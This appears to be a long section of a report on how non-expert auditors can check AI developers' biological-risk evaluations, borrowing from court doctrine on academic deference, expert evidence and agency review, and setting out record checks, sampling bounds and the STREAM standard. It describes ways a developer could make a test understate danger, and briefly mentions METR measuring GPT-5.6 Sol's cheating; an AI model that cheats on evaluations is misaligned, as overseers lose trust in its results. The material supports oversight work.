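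The hospital failed Alden in a report that it sent to Georgetown three days before his placement ended. One university committee then dismissed him and another upheld the decision. The court ruled for Georgetown without a trial. To get a trial, Alden needed evidence that the decision had no rational basis or was motivated by "bad faith or ill will unrelated to academic performance". His earlier record was weak enough to supply a rational basis, and Drood had at least twice seen him describe a patient's laboratory reports inaccurately. The judges reasoned that even if Drood did bear him ill will, it came from Alden's absences, and attendance is part of academic performance.

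Three other doctors at the hospital agreed with the failing grade, and the judges gave weight to that too. Their agreement was less independent than it looks, because the report that failed Alden repeated many of Drood's comments, and Drood's opinion may have been influenced by his friend's. An auditor could make the same mistake by counting how many reviewers approved a set of marks without asking whether each had looked at the answers first.

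### English and German courts

In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), the English Court of Appeal made a distinction similar to the American one. It treated the mark a student deserves as a matter of academic judgment, which courts should not review. But it accepted that a student can sue when a university breaks its own rules.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected blanket deference to examiners in two decisions of 17 April 1991 (BVerfGE 84, 34 and BVerfGE 84, 59) on the state examinations that control entry to law and medicine. It held that such deference violated the constitution's guarantees of free choice of occupation and effective court review. Examiners kept some latitude over matters that depend on experience of many candidates, such as how difficult a question was and how heavily an error should count. But when examiner and candidate disagree about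 the subject itself, a court must decide, with help from expert witnesses if necessary. An examiner may not mark an answer wrong if it is tenable and the candidate has supported it with weighty arguments.

A candidate who chose the less favoured of two possible correct answers would therefore have a much better case in Germany than in New York. German judges know no more medicine than American ones, but they can review an answer because they can consult an expert and because their constitution makes the result important enough to justify the effort. So American deference is partly a choice about how much effort to spend on a disputed mark, and an auditor has to make a similar choice.

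### The argument over deference

*Judicial Deference to Academic Decisions* (Lee, 2022) describes how American scholars turned against deference, mainly in cases where university teachers sued over jobs and promotions. Richard Yurko argued in 1980 that deference made discrimination claims circular. Courts deferred unless the teacher could prove discrimination, and few teachers could prove it because courts deferred. He also doubted that judges were as unqualified as they claimed, since they regularly decide what caused a complex industrial accident, or whether two pieces of music are similar enough to infringe copyright, without being engineers or musicians. Guillermo Dekat later added that courts had ruled on discrimination claims in accounting, engineering and chemistry, and saw no reason to hesitate when the employer was a university.

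Deference over students' grades has had more support. Thomas Schweitzer concluded in 1992 that it was generally appropriate, and James Leonard argued in 1996 that judges must rely on academic expertise because they are not competent to review academic standards. Yurko's examples weaken Leonard's argument but don't refute it. In an accident case, the judge hears experts from both sides under rules of evidence developed for the purpose. Courts could do the same for every disputed essay, but it would be very expensive, so the low cost of deference is a better defence of it than judges' lack of expertise.

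Some courts have since limited the doctrine. In *Mawakana*, a 2019 case about a law professor's claim of racial discrimination, a federal appeals court held that the deference in *Ewing* assumed the university had acted in good faith, which a court cannot assume when good faith is in dispute. Lee finds that judges now examine universities' evidence more closely, although universities still usually win. She sees no trend away from deference in students' cases.

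Students who successfully challenge their grades in court often have a procedural complaint. In 1997 a federal court ordered a Texas law school to change a student's D to a pass because the school had not followed its own procedure for grade disputes. In 2020 an Ohio appeals court decided that a jury should hear a doctoral student's claim that two professors had graded his exam irregularly. A student who shows only that the graders may have been mistaken is less likely to win. In a 2015 disability case, a federal appeals court found that the alleged faults in some professors' grading suggested at most an error, which was not evidence of discrimination.

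### Whether the reasons apply to a developer

A developer that hires or employs the people who grade its model asks outsiders for trust similar to what courts give a university. The table shows how far each of the courts' reasons for that trust applies to the developer.

| Reason for deference | Basis in the student cases | Does it hold for a developer grading its own model? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer does not know the subject | *Horowitz* | Yes, unless the auditor engages a specialist |
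| Grading calls for expert judgment | *Horowitz*, *Ewing* | Largely, though less for questions with a single clear answer |
| Review would bring endless suits | *Susan M.* | No |
| Academic freedom | *Ewing* | No |
| The graders are disinterested | Good faith in *Ewing*, as *Mawakana* reads it | No |
| The school has already heard an appeal | *Horowitz*, *Ewing*, *Alden* | Only if the developer arranges a real second review |

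The fear of endless lawsuits makes sense for universities, which issue vast numbers of grades to people with a reason to complain. But only a few companies build frontier models, and each runs a limited number of tests to determine whether a model needs more safeguards. Reviewers could examine those tests closely without being overwhelmed.

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on academic freedom, a constitutional interest of scholars and universities, and on the authority of states and local bodies over their own schools. A company testing a product for danger has a much weaker claim to be left alone, especially where legislators have called for an outside check. In a sex discrimination case that Lee quotes, a federal appeals court warned that deference must not become "judicial abdication of a responsibility entrusted to the courts by Congress". An auditor who accepts every technical judgment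 can likewise fail to do the job that a statute or contract created.

The biggest difference is in the graders' interests. Ewing's board had nothing obvious to gain by failing him, but a developer gains from a low score on a test of dangerous ability. Strict marking on such a test therefore favours the developer, even though it usually looks like rigour. In a test of safeguards, the developer benefits instead when a grader accepts a partial refusal as a full one. An auditor should work out which kind of error would suit the developer before looking at any marks.

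A wrong decision also harms different people in medical schools than in AI evaluations. In *Alden*, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals called deference especially appropriate in health care, because graduates will go on to treat the public. A medical school that wrongly fails a student causes that student a serious loss but harms no patient, whereas a grader who wrongly fails the nine answers in the virus test puts the public at risk. So deference, which helps protect the public when a medical school fails a student, can endanger it when a developer grades its model.

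There is also nobody to contest the grades on the virus test. The law student knew what she had written about Delaware law, had a strong reason to object to the zero, and could take her objection to court. But the developer is happy with the low score on the virus test, and the people whom the model might endanger can't see the answers, which may be too hazardous to publish. Courts can presume that grades are sound partly because students challenge the suspicious ones. An auditor can't rely on complaints to find out about the nine answers.

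The same gap affects internal appeals. If a developer has a review committee, it will hear only one side unless someone is assigned to argue that the score is too low. The seven physicians in *Horowitz* are a better model, because they examined the student themselves instead of reviewing her teachers' paperwork. An equivalent review would have outside virologists regrade the failed answers without seeing the original marks.

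### Applying the Ewing test to the virus evaluation

An auditor could still use the Ewing test as a minimum standard, even though several of the reasons behind it fail. For example, the auditor of the virus test would ask only whether the grading departed so far from accepted norms that nobody can have exercised professional judgment.

A non-expert could recognise some grading failures from the records or from interviews. A contractor might have marked a hundred long answers in twenty minutes, or used the rubric from a different test. The developer might have told the graders what total it hoped for, and the graders might then have changed marks without giving reasons. Courts have intervened over similar irregularities.

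The test is harder to apply to an AI grader because it presupposes a responsible person or committee. If virologists wrote the rubric and compared a good sample of the AI grader's marks with their own, the developer can say that the virologists supplied the professional judgment. It is hard to say who exercised that judgment if no virologist looked at the marks.

Suppose a qualified virologist read all the answers carefully but failed nine that most colleagues would have passed. The Ewing test would probably not catch this, because it protects careful professional judgment even when that judgment is mistaken. The coding test SWE-bench Verified would also have passed, because experts had reviewed every problem, even though they missed its faulty hidden tests. The German question, whether an answer that the grader failed was tenable, applies directly to the nine answers, but a non-expert auditor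 would need a virologist to answer it.

An auditor who finds no breach of the Ewing test can therefore report that qualified people graded the answers and that nothing suggested a failure to exercise judgment. This finding is useful evidence of how the developer behaved, but it does not support the figure of 62.

The test is weaker still where a profession has not settled its norms. The board that dismissed Ewing could rely on a national exam with a fixed pass mark and on its school's long practice in judging medical students. Frontier AI testing has few rules of that kind. METR's three ways of counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating gave three very different time horizons, and a developer could reasonably defend whichever it preferred. Hardly any choice would count as a departure from accepted norms, because there are none yet. The Ewing test is therefore least likely to catch bad judgments in the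 newest kinds of evaluation, where graders have had the least chance to learn from their mistakes.

A developer that grades against outside standards, such as a rubric from an independent body of virologists, would have a better claim to deference than one that wrote the rubric itself. In *Oyama*, a 2015 case that Lee describes, a federal appeals court deferred to the University of Hawaii's refusal to recommend a student for a teaching certificate, partly because the university had relied on standards set by state and federal law, a state teachers' board and a national accrediting body rather than on its own idea of a good teacher.

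Where no such standard exists, an auditor can still hold the developer to the grading procedure it wrote down before the test, much as English courts hold universities to their own rules. This works only if the procedure is specific. An auditor can check three things in "Two virologists will grade each answer independently, and a third will settle disagreements," but almost nothing in "qualified staff will review the answers."

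## How courts examine expert evidence they cannot judge themselves

Courts trust teachers' grades unless something has gone badly wrong, but they check expert testimony more closely. A party in a federal lawsuit who wants a jury to hear an expert must first show the judge that the expert's methods are reliable, even though the judge usually knows no more about the science than about a student's exam in the same subject. A judge who would refuse to reopen a virologist's grade on that exam might still refuse to let the virologist testify.

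### Daubert, Joiner and Kumho Tire

Before 1993, some federal courts used the Frye, or "general acceptance", test, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Supreme Court's Trilogy on Admissibility of Expert Testimony*. The judge asked whether the expert's field accepted the method, and so relied on that field's opinion.

The Supreme Court replaced this test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, comparisons of chemical structure and unpublished reanalyses of the human data. The Court told judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits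 the facts of the case. It suggested asking whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. None of these questions is decisive. The case went back to the appeals court, which again excluded the families' experts.

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned whether experts' data supported their conclusion. An electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice given massive doses developed a different type of tumour from his. The Court held that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion, and need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's "ipse dixit", or bare assertion.

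The expert's work in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) was more like a grader's. He inspected a burst tyre by sight and touch and concluded that it was defective. His rule was to blame the driver instead of the manufacturer only if a tyre showed at least two of four signs of misuse. The tyre was bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures. He found traces of all four signs but considered them too slight to count. The Court did not doubt his qualifications, but it saw no indication that other experts in the industry used his two-sign rule. It held that judges must check the reliability of every kind of expert, including those who rely on experience, and that experts must show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in their ordinary work.

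### Rule 702 and the burden of proof

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the main requirements from these cases. The current text in the U.S. Code, *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), requires the party offering a qualified expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

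A December 2023 amendment added the phrase "more likely than not" to the federal evidence rules. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the federal committee on those rules, gives a reason for the change in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Many courts had been leaving doubts about an expert's data or methods for the jury to weigh, though judges were supposed to settle them before the jury heard the expert. The official note to the amendment calls this practice "an incorrect application" of the rules, according to Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*.

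Concern about forensic experts also played a part. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts that Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a review of forensic testimony for the president's science advisers, asked the committee for an official note on keeping such testimony valid and not overstated. When he learned that a note could only accompany a rule change, he asked whether the committee could "change a comma" so that it could add one. In the eventual note, the committee advises forensic experts not to claim certainty if their method is subjective. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules* also covers this point. In AI safety evaluations, a virologist who marks long answers by judgment is also using a subjective method.

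Under the note to an earlier amendment, from 2000, an expert who relies on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. An expert who can't explain the reasoning has not met the burden, so a non-expert can reject the opinion without having to show that it is wrong.

In the student cases, the person challenging the grade had the burden of proof. If an audit of the virus test followed Rule 702 instead, the developer would have to show that the score of 62 was reliable. An auditor who received no evidence either way would then have to report that the developer had not shown this.

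### The virus test before a judge

Suppose the outcome of a lawsuit depended on whether the developer was right to release its model without extra safeguards. The developer calls its lead virologist to testify that a score of 62 showed the model could not coach an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus.

The judge would ask whether anyone had tested the link between the score and the danger, and could follow the answer without knowing any virology. The closest evidence is the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, which helps the developer a little because it found no clear benefit to novices. But the trial was too small to settle the question, and it provides no evidence that anything changes at a score of 70.

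The developer would find it hard to show peer review in the usual form, because publishing the questions might be dangerous. It could have shown them in confidence to virologists with no stake in the result. The Supreme Court treated publication as relevant but not essential. A judge should not give a completed review much weight without knowing what the reviewers did.

To answer the question about error rates, the developer needs evidence that its graders wrongly fail far fewer than one acceptable answer in nine. If the model had really given 70 acceptable answers, a grader who wrongly failed eight of them, about 11%, and made no other mistakes would have produced the reported 62. A non-expert can do this arithmetic and ask for the evidence. If the developer never measured the rate, the judge can conclude, without reading any of the answers, that the 62 lacks this support.

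Standards are easier to check because the developer can produce the rubric, the instructions to graders and the rule for settling disagreements, and the judge can see whether the graders followed them. A virologist still has to judge whether the rubric uses the right criteria for a good answer.

To apply the general acceptance test, a court must decide whose acceptance counts. Virologists might approve of the rubric while specialists in AI testing object that the model had only one attempt and no search tool. The developer's witness could speak for the virologists but probably isn't qualified to speak for the testing specialists. Under Rule 702, the judge could accept her as an expert on laboratory methods and refuse to hear her on elicitation.

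*Joiner* would probably weaken the witness's testimony most. In that case, infant mice given massive doses were a poor guide to the effects on an adult electrician. Similarly, testing a model with one attempt and no internet access may be a poor guide to what it can do in the hands of a determined user. The witness would have to explain why the test result applies to that situation. Saying only that, in her experience, a model scoring 62 is safe would be a bare assertion.

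Under *Kumho Tire*, the judge could also ask how the expert ordinarily works. If she would normally ask a colleague to check a difficult protocol, the judge could ask why one person's reading was enough in this case.

A judge might reasonably let her testify that 62 answers met the rubric but exclude her opinion that the model was safe. Admission only allows the jury to hear the testimony. It does not establish that the testimony is true, and the other side can still challenge it. Likewise, an auditor who stops after asking the Daubert questions has shown that the evidence deserves consideration, but not that its conclusion is correct.

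### Court-appointed experts

A judge who cannot choose between the parties' experts can appoint another under Federal Rule of Evidence 706. That expert must report any findings to the parties, who may question the expert before trial and during cross-examination in court. The parties may still call their own experts. In most civil cases, they share the cost of the appointed expert as the judge directs.

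Judges seldom use their power under Rule 706 to appoint their own experts. In a 1993 study for the federal courts, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only about one in five of the federal judges who responded had ever done so. They also found that the outcome on the disputed point almost always agreed with the appointed expert's advice. Judges who appoint an expert therefore tend to defer to that expert, although the expert has no client who needs a particular answer.

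In 1996, Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists to examine whether silicone breast implants cause disease throughout the body. No single specialist could have covered the question, so the panel had an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. About two years later, they reported that the evidence did not support a link. The virus test would need at least a virologist and a specialist in AI testing, and a developer is unlikely to wait two years for their report before releasing a model.

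### AI output with no expert behind it

All of this assumes that a person will answer for the opinion. If an AI model graded the hundred answers, the developer could send an employee who ran the grading program but knows nothing about how well it works.

Rule 702 covers AI output that a testifying expert relies on, but it doesn't clearly cover output introduced without an expert. In an abstract that appears in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the perpetrator, which no rule of evidence squarely prevents.

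The federal committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to the output itself. Under the revised draft of May 2026, the party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

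The draft's explanatory note, as Furman gives it, would be a useful checklist for assessing an AI grader. Judges would ask whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances close enough to the case. For example, tests on school biology answers would be little evidence of how well an AI grader marks virus protocols. Judges would also ask what records the system keeps and deletes, whether someone else can reproduce the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer had examined the system and could get access to it. According to the note, a machine's errors may also be harder to expose at trial than a witness's, because nobody can cross-examine a machine.

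Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the first version, with the Justice Department dissenting. An association of trial lawyers objected that the rule could apply to routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and other critics said that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants. The committee then narrowed the wording from "machine-generated" evidence to artificial intelligence, but decided to consult technologists before seeking more public comment. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

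The October 15 consultation did not settle the matter. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes how panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By November 3, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

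### Bazelon and Leventhal on technical records

Judges also review government agencies' technical decisions, which is closer to an auditor's job than screening a witness. The agency has already collected and weighed the evidence and written down its reasons, and a judge without its expertise must decide whether to uphold the decision.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a maker of lead additives challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's order to reduce lead in petrol. The agency could act if emissions from an additive would "endanger" public health, and the evidence on lead from car exhausts was suggestive but incomplete. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order five to four. Two judges in the majority, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, disagreed in separate opinions about how judges should handle such evidence.

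Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review mathematical and scientific evidence. He wanted courts to make sure agencies followed a procedure that exposed their reasoning to scientists and the public, who could find mistakes that judges would miss.

Leventhal replied that judges have to acquire whatever technical background a case requires. When they review the substance of a decision, they ask only whether the agency acted reasonably, but they can't judge even that in "a vacuum of understanding". Congress had given agencies broad powers on the assumption that courts would keep them within bounds. A court that approved decisions it did not understand would give the public false confidence in them.

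Each judge identified a weakness in the other's approach. Errors can survive good procedure, as they did in SWE-bench Verified, and careful study doesn't guarantee agreement. The dissenters in *Ethyl* examined the same evidence and concluded that it did not justify the order. For the virus test, an auditor following Bazelon would ask whether independent virologists had a chance to challenge the marks, while one following Leventhal would learn enough to understand why one attempt per question might produce a low score. An auditor has time to do both. Even an auditor who prefers Bazelon's approach would find it hard to do without Leventhal's, because someone who knows nothing about elicitation won't know which procedures to ask for.

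The Supreme Court limited Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), holding that courts generally cannot make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires. That limit does not apply to a private auditor, who can ask for extra procedures in the contract.

### Deference to agencies' science

The same nuclear-waste dispute returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. Nobody had yet built a permanent storage site, and the commission admitted that the assumption was uncertain.

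The Court upheld it unanimously. It said judges must generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". But the justices still examined the commission's reasoning. They noted that it had disclosed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose and balanced it with cautious assumptions elsewhere.

The justices deferred to a commission that Congress had made responsible for nuclear safety and that did not sell electricity. A developer could argue that its frontier AI testing deserves the same deference, but it has no such mandate and has a commercial interest in the results. An auditor can ask the justices' questions without deferring to the developer. In the virus test, the auditor would ask whether the developer disclosed that the model had only one attempt per question, and whether it allowed for that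 elsewhere, for instance by setting a lower threshold.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' forty-year practice of accepting agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from an agency's experience. The decision did not change their deference to agencies' factual findings and to policy choices within agencies' legal powers. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court again told judges to defer substantially to an agency's environmental analysis.

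The judge would therefore decide what an AI safety statute's definition of catastrophic risk means, but would still defer to an agency's finding that a particular model could help a novice grow a virus.

### How well judges do it

In a separate opinion in *Daubert*, Chief Justice Rehnquist feared that the ruling would turn judges into "amateur scientists". He admitted that he did not know what it meant to say that a theory's scientific status depends on its "falsifiability", which is whether a test could prove it wrong.

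In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 400 state trial judges, mainly by telephone, and asked them to explain how they would apply the Daubert criteria. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in screening experts. The table shows how many judges, in the researchers' assessment, clearly understood each criterion.

| Daubert criterion | Judges with a clear understanding |
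|---|---|
| General acceptance | 82% |
| Peer review and publication | 71% |
| Falsifiability | 6% |
| Error rate | 4% |

The judges did best on the criteria that depend on other experts' opinions and worst on those that require thinking about the method itself. The survey is 25 years old, and a judge may understand an idea better than a short telephone answer suggests, but these limitations don't easily explain such a wide gap.

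To test how judges treat flawed research, Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) sent 144 Florida judges a description of a sexual harassment case in which the plaintiff wanted to call a psychologist to testify. The psychologist's study was sound in one version. In the others, it lacked a control group, failed to separate two possible causes, or used an assistant who knew which result the researchers expected. Some judges also read that a peer-reviewed journal had published the study. Neither the flaws nor the publication significantly affected whether the judges would admit the testimony.

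With eight versions and about 18 judges for each, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It still suggests that many judges do not notice basic flaws in a study's design when they read about it on paper. That is worrying for auditors, who often work from a written description. (Experiments with non-expert judges of debates test a different arrangement, in which someone argues each side.)

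Judges became stricter after *Daubert*. Carol Krafka and colleagues (2002) found that 41% of federal judges surveyed in 1998 had limited or excluded some expert evidence in their most recent civil trial with experts, up from 25% in 1991. But excluding more evidence helps only if judges exclude the right evidence, and the Florida experiment gives reason to doubt that they do.

### What an auditor can borrow

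The burden of proof is the most useful idea auditors can take from the courts. An auditor can require the developer to explain in writing how it derived the score from the model's answers and how the score led to its decision about safeguards, and can treat a missing explanation as a finding. This works even if the auditor is as bad at spotting a flawed design as the Florida judges were, because the developer must explain its reasoning.

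The Daubert questions are less dependable when the auditor asking them has no technical training. An auditor who asks for an error rate needs to know whether the developer measured it on answers like those in the virus test and who decided which marks were errors. Studies of forensic examiners show how much those details matter. An auditor who records only that an error rate exists repeats the mistake of counting a review as proof.

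Courts also have legal powers to obtain information and deter lying. In a federal civil case, an expert hired to testify must ordinarily hand over a report giving every opinion, the reasons for it and the facts or data considered. Judges can order a party to produce documents and penalise it for refusing, and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. An auditor has only the access that a statute or contract provides. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The accord is voluntary, so those auditors will depend on the access they can negotiate with the companies that pay them.

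An auditor can interview graders but usually can't cross-examine them. In court, a lawyer can make a witness keep answering a question until the answer is clear, and can confront her with her earlier writing. A grader in an interview can decline to answer, or a manager can answer for her. The auditor could ask for the right to question graders alone and to report any refusal. This would provide some of the benefits of cross-examination.

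The opposing party is harder to replace. In *Kumho Tire*, the manufacturer had lawyers, money and a strong reason to look for weaknesses in the tyre expert's method, so the judge did not have to find them alone. Nobody has that role in the virus test unless the auditor hires someone to argue that the score is too low.

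## What an auditor can check from the records alone

An accountant who could not mark the answers in the virus test could still discover that the developer had run it four times and published the lowest score. Testing leaves records of who used the model, how much computing time each run took, when people edited the rubric, and what mark each answer received. An auditor can compare these records with the developer's statements by following the nine steps below in order. However, a developer with complete and honest records of a poor test will pass every step.

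### Claims, runs and logs

The auditor first lists, word for word, every claim the developer bases on the test. In the virus example, these would include the score of 62, the threshold of 70, the qualifications of the people who wrote the questions, and the statement that the model needs no extra safeguards. The auditor then notes which record would support each claim. Some claims may have no supporting record, and others may differ between the safety policy and the public announcement. Vague claims, like vague frameworks, give the auditor little to check.

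Next, the auditor asks for an inventory of every run, meaning every time the developer ran all or part of the test on the model. The inventory should include trial runs, crashed runs and runs by contractors, with the date, model version, settings and score of each. If four runs scored 62, 69, 71 and 73 and the developer published only the 62, that score is accurate but misleading. A complete inventory doesn't establish that the testing was adequate, because a developer that ran one weak test once could also provide one.

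The developer compiles the inventory, so the auditor needs to compare it with records kept for other reasons. Computing logs show when a model was running, and access logs show who was using it. If the testing team's account was active on six days and the inventory lists runs on only four, the developer has to explain the other two. Bills can also show a mismatch, such as a contractor's invoice for marking 400 answers when the report covers only 100. The best records to use are ones that the testing team cannot edit. These checks can still miss an extra run, because a hundred questions take little computing time and a developer could hide the run among its ordinary use of the model.

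### Dates, exclusions and versions

The auditor then puts the rubric, the threshold and the results in date order, including later edits. If someone raised the threshold from 60 to 70 the day after the score of 62 came back, the developer needs a strong justification. Staff may have seen early results before the official run, so the auditor should also ask when each person who could change the rubric or threshold first saw any scores. A developer can still choose a convenient threshold before the new model is tested. If its last model scored 55, it can guess months before the test that the next will score in the sixties, and set the threshold at 70.

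The auditor should also find out who excluded each run or answer, why, and whether that person already knew the score, and then recalculate the result with it included. The developer should have applied each reason for exclusion consistently. If it dropped a run that scored 74, citing a failed connection, the auditor can check whether it kept lower-scoring runs with the same fault. A rule written in advance and applied consistently may still be a bad one. For example, a rule that removes every answer the graders found hard to mark might remove the most dangerous answers.

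Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so the auditor has to confirm that the model tested is the one released. A simple way is to compare the hashes of the two model files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Even if the hashes match, users may get a different product, because the developer might test the model without a search tool and then sell it with one. The auditor should also find out which safeguards were active during testing, since a model that refuses to answer will score badly even if it could have answered correctly.

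### Scores, transcripts and departures from the plan

An auditor can recompute the score by applying the published scoring rule to the individual grades, without looking at the developer's total. This can expose addition errors, missing answers, or questions that counted for more than others without the developer saying so. It doesn't show whether the individual grades are correct.

The auditor then reads a sample of transcripts, the full records of what the model received and wrote. The auditor, not the developer, should choose the sample at random from the reconciled inventory. An auditor with no training in biology can check whether the model received the right question, had the tools and time the developer reported, and got the same mark in the grader's file as in the score sheet. The auditor can also easily recognise blank answers, error messages, answers cut off halfway, and refusals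 that the grader marked as failures. Those refusals matter because a model that declines to help may still be able to. The auditor can't tell whether a fluent answer about growing cells would work, or whether the developer has filled the test with questions that look hard but have little to do with the danger.

Finally, the auditor compares what happened with the developer's written plan and lists every departure, such as using one grader instead of two, or 100 questions instead of 120. The auditor can publish this list without judging how much each item matters. Some departures improve an evaluation, as when OpenAI's change of settings on ARC-AGI-3 made the result more informative. An empty list doesn't show that the evaluation was good, because the developer may have followed a poor plan exactly.

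### How many records to sample

Suppose a share p of the records contains a discrepancy, such as a mark in the score sheet that differs from the one in the grader's file. The chance that a randomly chosen record is clean is 1 − p. If the full set is much larger than the sample, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the highest p at which a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

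| Records sampled, all clean | 95% upper bound on the discrepancy rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

An auditor who finds no discrepancies in a random sample of 59 records can report, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 5% of all the records contain one. If one of the 59 has a discrepancy, the bound rises to about 8%, and the auditor should find out what caused it before sampling more.

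The calculation works only for a random sample from a complete list, and it is slightly too cautious for small sets. If there are 100 answers in total and a sample of 59 has no discrepancies, the full set has at most three at the same level of confidence, though an auditor with only 100 answers may as well check them all.

A random sample can easily miss a few deliberate changes. If someone altered nine records out of 10,000, a sample of 300 would have only about a 24% chance of including any of them. When a score is close to its threshold, the auditor should therefore also check all the records that could change the outcome, which in the virus test are the 38 failed answers.

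The bound applies only to errors the auditor would recognise. Wrong marks copied correctly onto the score sheet, like the nine in the virus test, do not count as discrepancies. Sampling 300 records instead of 59 gives a tighter bound on copying and recording errors, but it does not show whether the marks are right or whether the questions measure the danger.

### The STREAM reporting standard

A reporting standard can list the facts an auditor should look for. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for tests of chemical and biological abilities, written with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for what a developer's published report should contain. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, which earns half a point, and a fuller one, which earns a whole point. Some criteria are alternatives, so 23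 of the 28 would apply to the virus test if people graded it and other people took it for comparison.

The criteria are concrete. For example, a report must at a minimum state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. For full credit, it must give the score ranges that would count as evidence, briefly justify them, and state whether the developer chose them before or after running the test. To help different reviewers reach similar scores, McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two real reports using a late draft of the criteria, then clarified the wording.

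Any careful reader can check whether a report includes most of the items in the standard. This is possible even for reports whose writers had never seen the standard, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) shows with three frontier model reports from spring 2025. An auditor with access to the records can also check whether many of the statements are true, but deciding whether the developer's work was good enough usually takes an expert.

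| STREAM category | What a non-expert can verify from records | What takes an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | When the developer set the score ranges; whether the sample question came from the test | Whether the test is a good proxy for the danger |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number of questions; graders' qualifications; how many people graded each answer and whether they knew who wrote it | Whether the rubric and the marks are right |
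| Elicitation (3) | Model version, active safeguards, tools and time limits | Whether the model could have done much better |
| Model performance (3) | Number of runs; average and highest scores | Whether the alternative conditions tested were the important ones |
| Comparison with people or another baseline (5) | Who took part, how the developer recruited them and how they scored | Whether they were the right people to compare with |
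| Interpretation (5) | Time between results and release; written disagreements among staff | Whether the conclusion follows from the results |

The last category is the easiest for a non-expert to overlook. A developer should report how long it allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what they meant. An auditor can check both against calendars and emails. If the results of the virus test arrived on a Thursday evening and the model went on sale the next morning, even an auditor who knows no biology has reason to doubt that anyone considered them carefully.

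The virus test could get full marks on STREAM and still be a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard even if the evaluation in it is highly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. In their own example of exemplary grading, three graders per question discuss their disagreements and exclude the 7% of responses on which they can't agree. An auditor can confirm the 7% figure, but only a specialist could tell whether the excluded responses included the most worrying ones.

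Developers may also leave out details that could help an attacker. They keep the credit if they show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms this in the report. A non-expert can check whether the confirmation is genuine and what exactly it covers. For example, "we received the questions" is much weaker than "we reviewed the questions and found them suitable".

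### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

An auditor can also use records to check whether a company follows its own rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which an outsider assesses whether a developer complies with its published safety framework. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to control the risks. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, and two of them, Anthropic and G42, had committed to compliance reviews. The paper is about voluntary reviews, but the audits Illinois will require from 2028 are similar.

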